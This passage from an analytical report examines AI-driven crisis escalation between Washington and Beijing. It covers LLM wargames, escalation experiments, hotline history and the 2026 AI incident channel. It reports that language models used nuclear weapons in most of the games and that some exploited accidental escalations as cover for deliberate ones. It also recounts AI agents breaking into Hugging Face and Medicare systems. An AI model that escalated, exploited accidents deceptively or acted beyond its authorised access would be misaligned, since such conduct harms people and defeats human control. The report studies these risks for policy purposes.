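|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| Games that ended in a knockout | 8 | 11 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median peak of escalation | 175 | 900 |
| Claude's median peak of escalation | About 850 | About 850 |
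| Cases of all-out nuclear war | 0 | 3 |

Games with a deadline ended differently from those without one, mostly because GPT-5.2 played them differently. It held back and lost when there was no deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game, after concluding in at least one that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Its opponents misjudged it because they had learned to expect restraint. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, and two ended on the deadline turn with a nuclear strike.

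Chance could explain some of the contrast. If all-out war had occurred in three of the 21 games at random, all three would have been among the 12 deadline games about one time in six. GPT-5.2's change is harder to attribute to chance. If deadlines made no difference, all six of its wins in 12 games would have come in deadline games only about three times in a hundred. Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

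The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. Every game in which leaders feared a first strike or the fall of their regime had a deadline, and either fear might lead a player to escalate even without one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario, but he thinks the deadline is the likelier cause because the models behaved fairly consistently across scenarios. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would have separated the two effects.

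Two of the three all-out wars were also accidental. When a model chose a nuclear action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and GPT-5.2 reached all-out war both times in this way. It had already chosen extreme actions, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, complained that Payne sometimes glossed over the accidents, and pointed out that both games ended at once, so no one could respond to the news that the escalation was unintended.

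The models used nuclear weapons even without a deadline. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, or 20 of 21. The exception was a game without a deadline in which GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The models therefore used nuclear weapons in eight of the nine games without a deadline and in all 12 with one. Human leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so the models are a poor guide to how often leaders would use them.

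The models also went through the same three steps in every turn of these games, so the deadline did not rush them. They assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then decided. Near the deadline, however, a losing player had no later chance to recover. The results are therefore about how a player behaves when it thinks its chances are running out, and they would apply just as well to a crisis that lasted for months. Chinese leaders who believed they were losing Taiwan for good might feel this pressure even with weeks to decide.

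The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Futurism quotes Schneider saying of such results that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". However, Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a side won by gaining enough of it. No rule rewarded the two sides for settling. Conceding would usually have helped the opponent win, so these games are a poor test of whether leaders could agree to stop.

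The accident rule is more useful for thinking about AI incidents. When the game replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory action, that model knew it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. About 86 percent of games included at least one accident. This is largely a result of the odds Payne chose, since a game with 20 nuclear actions, each with a 10 percent risk of an accident, would have at least one accident 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

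Some models treated their own accidents as an advantage. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident had opened a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now think the model was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude wrote that the opponent did not know Claude's escalation was accidental, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate one. A government whose software had attacked another country by mistake might see the same opportunity. Its rival would then have good reason to doubt a claim of accident, even a true one, as China did after the Belgrade bombing.

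### Experiments with individuals

Wargames involve so many decisions that it can be hard to tell which part of the scenario caused a result. Survey experiments are simpler, because researchers change one or two details of a scenario and ask people what they would support. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that differed in method and damage. People were considerably more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the damage was the same.

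This fits the restraint in Schneider's wargame and states' usually mild responses to real cyberattacks. It also suggests that an American president could take time over a cyber incident without much public anger. But the respondents were not officials, and they faced no adversary who might strike again while they deliberated. For an armed drone that kills sailors, the conventional part of the experiment is probably the better guide.

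Other experiments test how far people trust machines. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Many senior officials probably know a little about AI, so they may be more inclined than specialists to accept a quick answer from an AI system about who is responsible for an attack, and to think recognition time is over when it is not.

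Governments may also have a reason to give automated systems control on purpose. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who found that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less power to call off the attack. RAND's players seem to have had the same idea when they used autonomy settings to show resolve, though such threats may work well only until the machine makes a mistake.

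Experiments on haste have mostly involved ordinary people and small sums of money. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who had to decide within ten seconds gave more to a common pot than people who had to wait. In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues reported results from 21 laboratories that repeated the experiment. The difference disappeared when the analysis included the many participants who missed the ten-second limit. Haste alone may therefore make people neither kinder nor more hostile, but a game about sharing money is very different from deciding how to respond to an incoming missile.

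A Patriot crew's shootdown of a British Tornado in 2003 is better evidence about officers under pressure, but it is a single case, and it came to light because it went wrong. An experiment could measure how many crews would have waited in the same situation.

### What turns leave out

If two drone swarms reacted to each other every two seconds and news of the clash took ten minutes to reach either government, the swarms could react 300 times before any official knew there was a decision to make. In a turn-based game, each side learns what the other did and can reconsider after a single exchange, however long a turn is supposed to last.

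To represent machine speed, a game's designers would therefore have to let weapons with permission to fire act many times between the players' turns, rather than just speed up the story. RAND's autonomy settings were a step in that direction.

| Study | Players | What differed between games | How the design handled time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | People | The autonomy settings that players chose | The speed of the machines affected the outcome, but there was no slower game for comparison |
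| Schneider and colleagues | 580 people | Cyber weapons and weaknesses in nuclear command | Not one of the things that varied |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts, and three language models | The weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, China's reaction | Every team planned for the next seven days |
| CSIS | Members of Congress against an AI agent | Nothing, since they played once | Three moves, with no variation in warning time |
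| Rivera and colleagues | Five language models | The model and the opening scenario | Each turn was one day |
| Payne | Three language models | The model, the story and the deadline | A final turn in 12 of 21 games |

Most of these designs also remove the problem of recognizing what happened and who did it. In Payne's game, each side sees at once what the other has done, and only the intention is hidden. Lamparth and colleagues told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended. Their players never had to work out whose software had attacked, as Hugging Face had to in July 2026. Players also had no direct contact with the other side. Payne's models could announce their intentions, but the opponent read each announcement only in the next turn. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, nobody played China, so the teams could not call their counterparts.

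None of these games therefore tests the condition that contact must come before the next step. A game that did would give some teams a short time and others a long time before an automatic retaliation. It would also delay news of the attack and have real people play the other side, who might or might not answer the telephone. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, argues in *Play to prevent* that governments and other funders should support more experimental wargames, and mentions compressed timelines as an effect of AI that may have great strategic consequences.

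Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need many players. Suppose 30 percent of teams escalated when they had plenty of time and 60 percent when they had little. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 40 teams in each group. With teams the size of those in the misfire game, that is roughly 360 people for one side of the crisis. The players on the other side should ideally be Chinese officials or people who have worked with them. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American perspective, and Americans playing Beijing may well answer the telephone sooner than Beijing would.

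## Direct lines and agreements between Washington and Beijing

Washington and Beijing have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and have agreed on several more since then. Wargames cannot show how soon Beijing would answer a call, but there is a record of how the real lines have been used. The most important facts about each line are how fast it can carry a message and whether anybody answered when the other side needed them to.

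The idea of a direct line between leaders came out of the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter that opened the way to a settlement. It took about half a day to reach the White House, because the US embassy in Moscow had to translate it and cable it in parts. The Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his own cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev accepted terms two days later, he had his reply read out on Moscow radio to save time.

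The US–Soviet hotline opened in August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side would get a written text it could translate and think about. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. About three hours after the attack began, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US carrier aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Very little of that time was spent transmitting the message, because Washington first had to learn who had attacked the ship.

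### The lines to Beijing

The presidential line lets the two leaders talk in real time, but Jiang made Clinton wait most of a week to speak with him in 1999, and neither president used the line in 2001 before the EP-3's crew came home.

In February 2008 the two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link of their own. They normally schedule calls in advance, which makes the link less suited to emergencies. It has still been useful. In October 2020 US intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021 to reassure him. Both sides wanted these conversations, and neither was within hours of taking a further step.

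Kurt Campbell, then the White House official responsible for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had tried the hotlines, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cut military contacts. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying the South China Morning Post, describes this as suspending the hotline, but the measures Beijing announced were cancelled meetings, including talks between regional commanders and talks on safety at sea.

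During this break, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defence ministers. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one. Over the next week US fighters shot down three more unidentified objects over North America. President Biden said on 16 February that these probably belonged to companies, hobbyists or researchers, but for several days American officials couldn't rule out that they were Chinese. A call might have shortened their recognition time, because they could have asked whether the objects belonged to China.

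After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the two countries' defence ministers did not speak by telephone or video until April 2024, 14 months after Washington requested a call. The US secretary of state met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks after the shootdown, so the wait depended heavily on whom Washington was trying to reach.

In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, but UA.News reports that use of the channel stayed limited. In October 2025 the defence ministers, Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun, agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems, according to Mail.ru's *США и Китай договорились о создании каналов связи между военными* (2025). Since the two governments keep agreeing to set up channels, the obstacle to contact is probably not a lack of phone lines.

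| Arrangement | How fast it can carry a message | Whether anyone answered |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Minutes, plus translation | Yes, both sides used it in the 1967 war |
| US–China presidential line, 1998 | Immediately | Not for most of a week in 1999 |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Immediately, once both ministries agree on a time | Yes in 2020, no in February 2023 |
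| AI incident channel, agreed in 2026 | Unknown, since neither government has described it | No publicly known use |

Advance notification has a better record. United Daily News' *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄* (2026) reports that in 2014 the two militaries signed memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet, and that in 2015 they added an annex on air encounters. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, the Pentagon said it had received some advance notice. As with the missile tests of 1996, the warning meant that American officials didn't have to identify the launch while the missile was in the air. Notification works only for events that a government plans, so it can't cover accidents.

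### From nuclear control to an incident channel

The first AI agreement between the two presidents dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington gave up nothing, because the Pentagon had already made a similar promise in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, quotes that promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks, conventional weapons or the software that might be used to warn a president of incoming missiles. It also provides no way to check compliance.

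Economic officials negotiated the AI incident channel. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, on 20 September 2026 and said the next day that they had agreed on an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent wanted the two sides to discuss protocols next and agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for any state. China's commerce ministry described the arrangement in similar terms and said that He and Bessent had already held the first session of a wider AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

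The two governments then published separate lists of results from Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted its main points. Xinhua published the Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

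| Subject | White House list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Line for incidents | The two countries agreed to establish one | The two sides agree to establish one |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Not included | The militaries agree to conclude one "as soon as possible" |

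The two texts match on the channel, and each gives it one sentence. Neither defines an incident, names an office, sets a deadline for replies or requires anyone to report anything.

The military memorandum is the larger difference. Chinese officials added it after their eight numbered points. United Daily News, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed it by 27 September. The Chinese announcement left open whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set rules for using the existing ones or define what should trigger a call.

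Beijing seems to have wanted the military memorandum more than Washington did. Kommersant's *SCMP: США и Китай пытаются согласовать военный меморандум* (2026), which also relays the South China Morning Post, reports that China proposed the memorandum and that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and Beijing took ten days to confirm the meeting. Experts told the newspaper that the group works at a fairly low level, and that existing arrangements suit accidental collisions at sea or in the air but not a large crisis over Taiwan. The two sides were still negotiating just before the Shenzhen summit.

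A serious AI incident could therefore involve two groups of officials. Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue through the trade and economic talks, while the defence ministries handle the military memorandum. If American software broke into a Chinese port during a naval stand-off, an official on the economic side might know that it was an accident, while the power to hold fire might lie with a military officer. In 2001 the Chinese foreign ministry promised access to the EP-3's crew before it could get the officers on Hainan to allow it. If a message went to the wrong ministry, finding the right one would add hours to contact time.

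### Triggers, staff and company reports

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing had agreed on a direct line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two governments to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

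The two governments then confirmed the next session of the dialogue for the 27th, after several rounds of preparation on the agenda, participants and topics, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is not clear whether the session took place. If it did, the two sides still had most of the details to settle. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

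Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins had happened between the United States and China, Triolo's threshold would have covered both and Chan's probably neither, although Australia's prime minister did raise the Medicare breach with OpenAI's chief executive.

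A low threshold for using the line would produce many messages, most of them about trivial break-ins, and a serious one might get lost among them. But the people at each end would also speak often and know each other's names, and an unanswered message would stand out. A line used only for disasters might go untested for years. The operators of the US–Soviet hotline avoided this by sending test messages around the clock.

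Staffing is also undecided. Triolo thinks each government would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defines an incident "and who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987 are a useful precedent. They have staff on duty day and night, and in 2013 the two governments began using the link between them for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the US election. Moscow received the message, but Washington still couldn't stop the interference.

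Before either government can warn the other about an AI incident, it has to learn of the incident itself. Triolo said both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Some such rules already exist. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within one to four hours. The Chinese rule mainly concerns victims, who may know they were attacked but not by whom.

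### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but he was expressing a general wish, not setting a rule about weapons.

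Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He had resisted guardrails in September, and he gave no details of what these would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also signed up to a written declaration in Shenzhen, agreeing to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks.

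Bessent at one point described the understanding as covering any military decision that AI makes, and at another as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would hardly apply to a flash war, because an automated battery that returns fire for four minutes or a drone swarm that reacts to a glint of sunlight is not launching a major operation. The broader version would cover both, but it would also seem to forbid the automatic missile defences on warships, which exist because a crew may have only half a minute to respond. Neither navy is likely to switch those off, so the broader version could hold only if a sailor who turned the system on that morning counted as "involved".

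TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding may still give officials a starting point for writing the detail, but as it stands, it cannot give anyone more time to respond.

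### Shortening recognition and contact time

Incident reporting and staffed desks would help if the warning reached the other capital before its next step. When the government whose software caused the trouble is the one that calls, the time until its warning arrives is

company notices + company reports + government decides + message gets through

The table calculates this using invented figures, except for the 24 hours in the first column, which is California's limit for the most dangerous incidents.

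| Stage | Slow reporting | Reporting within an hour | Reporting within an hour, and a duty officer who may send the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company notices | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Company reports | 24 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Government decides to warn | 6 hours | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| Message gets through | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 30 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |

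If the other country plans to retaliate after six hours, only the last arrangement is fast enough. Better equipment could save at most ten minutes in any column. Most of the delay comes from the company's lawyers and the government's meetings, so a reporting rule and written authority for a duty officer would save more time than a new telephone.

The figure for how long it takes to notice an incident is optimistic. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, and no reporting deadline starts until a company knows about the incident. Staff at a victim's desk might know sooner, which is a reason to let the desks warn each other and share clues, such as server names, without first accusing anyone.

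Some incidents need more than technical staff. Melanie Sisson told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A desk could speed this up too, if it had standing permission to wake senior officials. Without that permission, the presidents would still be slow to respond, even if the engineers were fast.

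### Lengthening the response window

A mutual promise to pause would act on W instead, but its effect would depend heavily on when the pause begins. Suppose each government promises to hold its fire for 12 hours after receiving a warning, and the warning takes 1 hour 50 minutes to arrive, as in the fastest case above. An automated battery with permission to hit back after ten minutes would have fired 100 minutes before the pause began. The pause would then protect only against the second and later steps.

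To cover the first step, the pause has to begin with the event itself, so each military must write it into its standing orders and software in advance. The order might be that no machine may strike back at a target outside the immediate fight until a named officer approves. Each government could adopt this limit on pre-delegated response by itself, and the two militaries would not need to rely on calls to each other in the first ten minutes.

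Such an order has to allow self-defence. A ship should still be able to shoot down an incoming missile, and a network operator should still be able to block an intruder or unplug a server. The limit would apply to attacking the launcher or breaking into the computer the intruder came from. That line is fairly clear in missile defence but less clear in cyberspace, because an intruder often works through computers that belong to somebody else, as OpenAI's agents did when they used an American cloud service to attack Hugging Face. Shutting down such a computer in another country could look like an attack.

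*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less confidence governments have in their second-strike forces, the more reason they have to use AI in dangerous ways. Leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision may authorise nuclear responses in advance or plan to launch on warning. The government that most needed limits on delegation would then find them hardest to accept. China has been enlarging its nuclear arsenal for several years, which may make its leaders more confident, though American planners are unlikely to welcome this.

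### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The same article suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years and sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles, to signal their intentions, and to give notice of exercises that might endanger other ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons, which may be one reason both navies accepted it.

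An agreement like this that covered autonomous systems could serve some of the purposes of both kinds of proposal. If the two militaries told each other which autonomous systems they were using and how those systems signal their status, a captain who met an unfamiliar drone would identify it faster. Rules against mock attacks and close approaches would make either side's software less likely to detect a threat, so fewer encounters would require a response. Officers could also use the annual meeting to explain an accident without a summit.

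The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which China and the United States signed in 1998, is weaker than the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement because it provides for meetings rather than rules. The two countries' 2014 memoranda came closer to the 1972 model. All these agreements depend on each side seeing what the other does, as when a navy films a ship that cuts across its bow. Neither side can film the other's software, and a cyber agent has no hull or flag. An incidents agreement would therefore suit drones and unmanned ships in the Taiwan Strait much better than AI agents on the internet.

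A navy-to-navy meeting would also have no reason to discuss the civilian cases, since the agents that caused trouble in 2026 belonged to companies such as OpenAI.

### Why the lines might still fail

A government can leave a hotline unanswered on purpose. Chinese officials have sometimes compared crisis hotlines to seat belts for a reckless driver, meaning that they encourage the United States to operate ships and aircraft closer to China than it should. On that view, leaving a call unanswered makes the Americans more cautious. The events of 2026 complicate this view, because Beijing proposed the military memorandum and Washington's own departments held it up. But Beijing may want a memorandum in November and still choose not to answer during a crisis.

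Washington and Beijing could agree that the desk at each end will confirm within a few minutes that a message has arrived and that a named person has read it, without promising an answer. This would commit nobody to a position, so Chinese officials might be able to do it even while they wait for their leaders to decide, as Carla Freeman described. The caller would at least know that the warning had got through. If Beijing had done this in February 2023, the Pentagon still would not have had a conversation, but it could have passed on a list of questions.

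The other side may not believe a warning even if it gets through. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and quoted by AFP, said it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Officials can also lie in direct talks. On 18 October 1962, the Soviet foreign minister told Kennedy in person that Soviet weapons in Cuba were defensive, when Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles.

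A little probability shows what makes a warning worth believing. Suppose a government thinks that an attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. If a country whose software had an accident would send a message saying so 90 percent of the time, and a deliberate attacker would send the same message 80 percent of the time, the chance that it was an accident after the message arrives is

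0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53 percent

The message has barely changed anything, because a liar would have sent it too. Now suppose that the caller also hands over server addresses and access keys and visibly shuts the system down, and that a deliberate attacker would do this only 20 percent of the time. The chance rises to

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82 percent

The percentages are invented, but they suggest that the channel should be able to carry technical evidence as well as assurances. That evidence is sensitive, and Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is still close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

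A military that pauses can also lose its advantage, and both sides want to act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He also said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A commander who expects to win by being faster has little reason to accept a rule that makes both sides equally slow, unless he fears mistakes by his own machines more than he values speed.

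The risk of pausing depends on the weapon. A government that waits a day before retaliating for a cyberattack can usually still retaliate, although its opponent may use the day to block some of the routes into its own networks. A ship's captain who waits for permission to hit a missile battery on the Chinese coast may lose the ship. Washington and Beijing could therefore probably agree to pause after a break-in by AI agents, when no shots have been fired, well before they could agree to do the same with armed drones and missiles around Taiwan.
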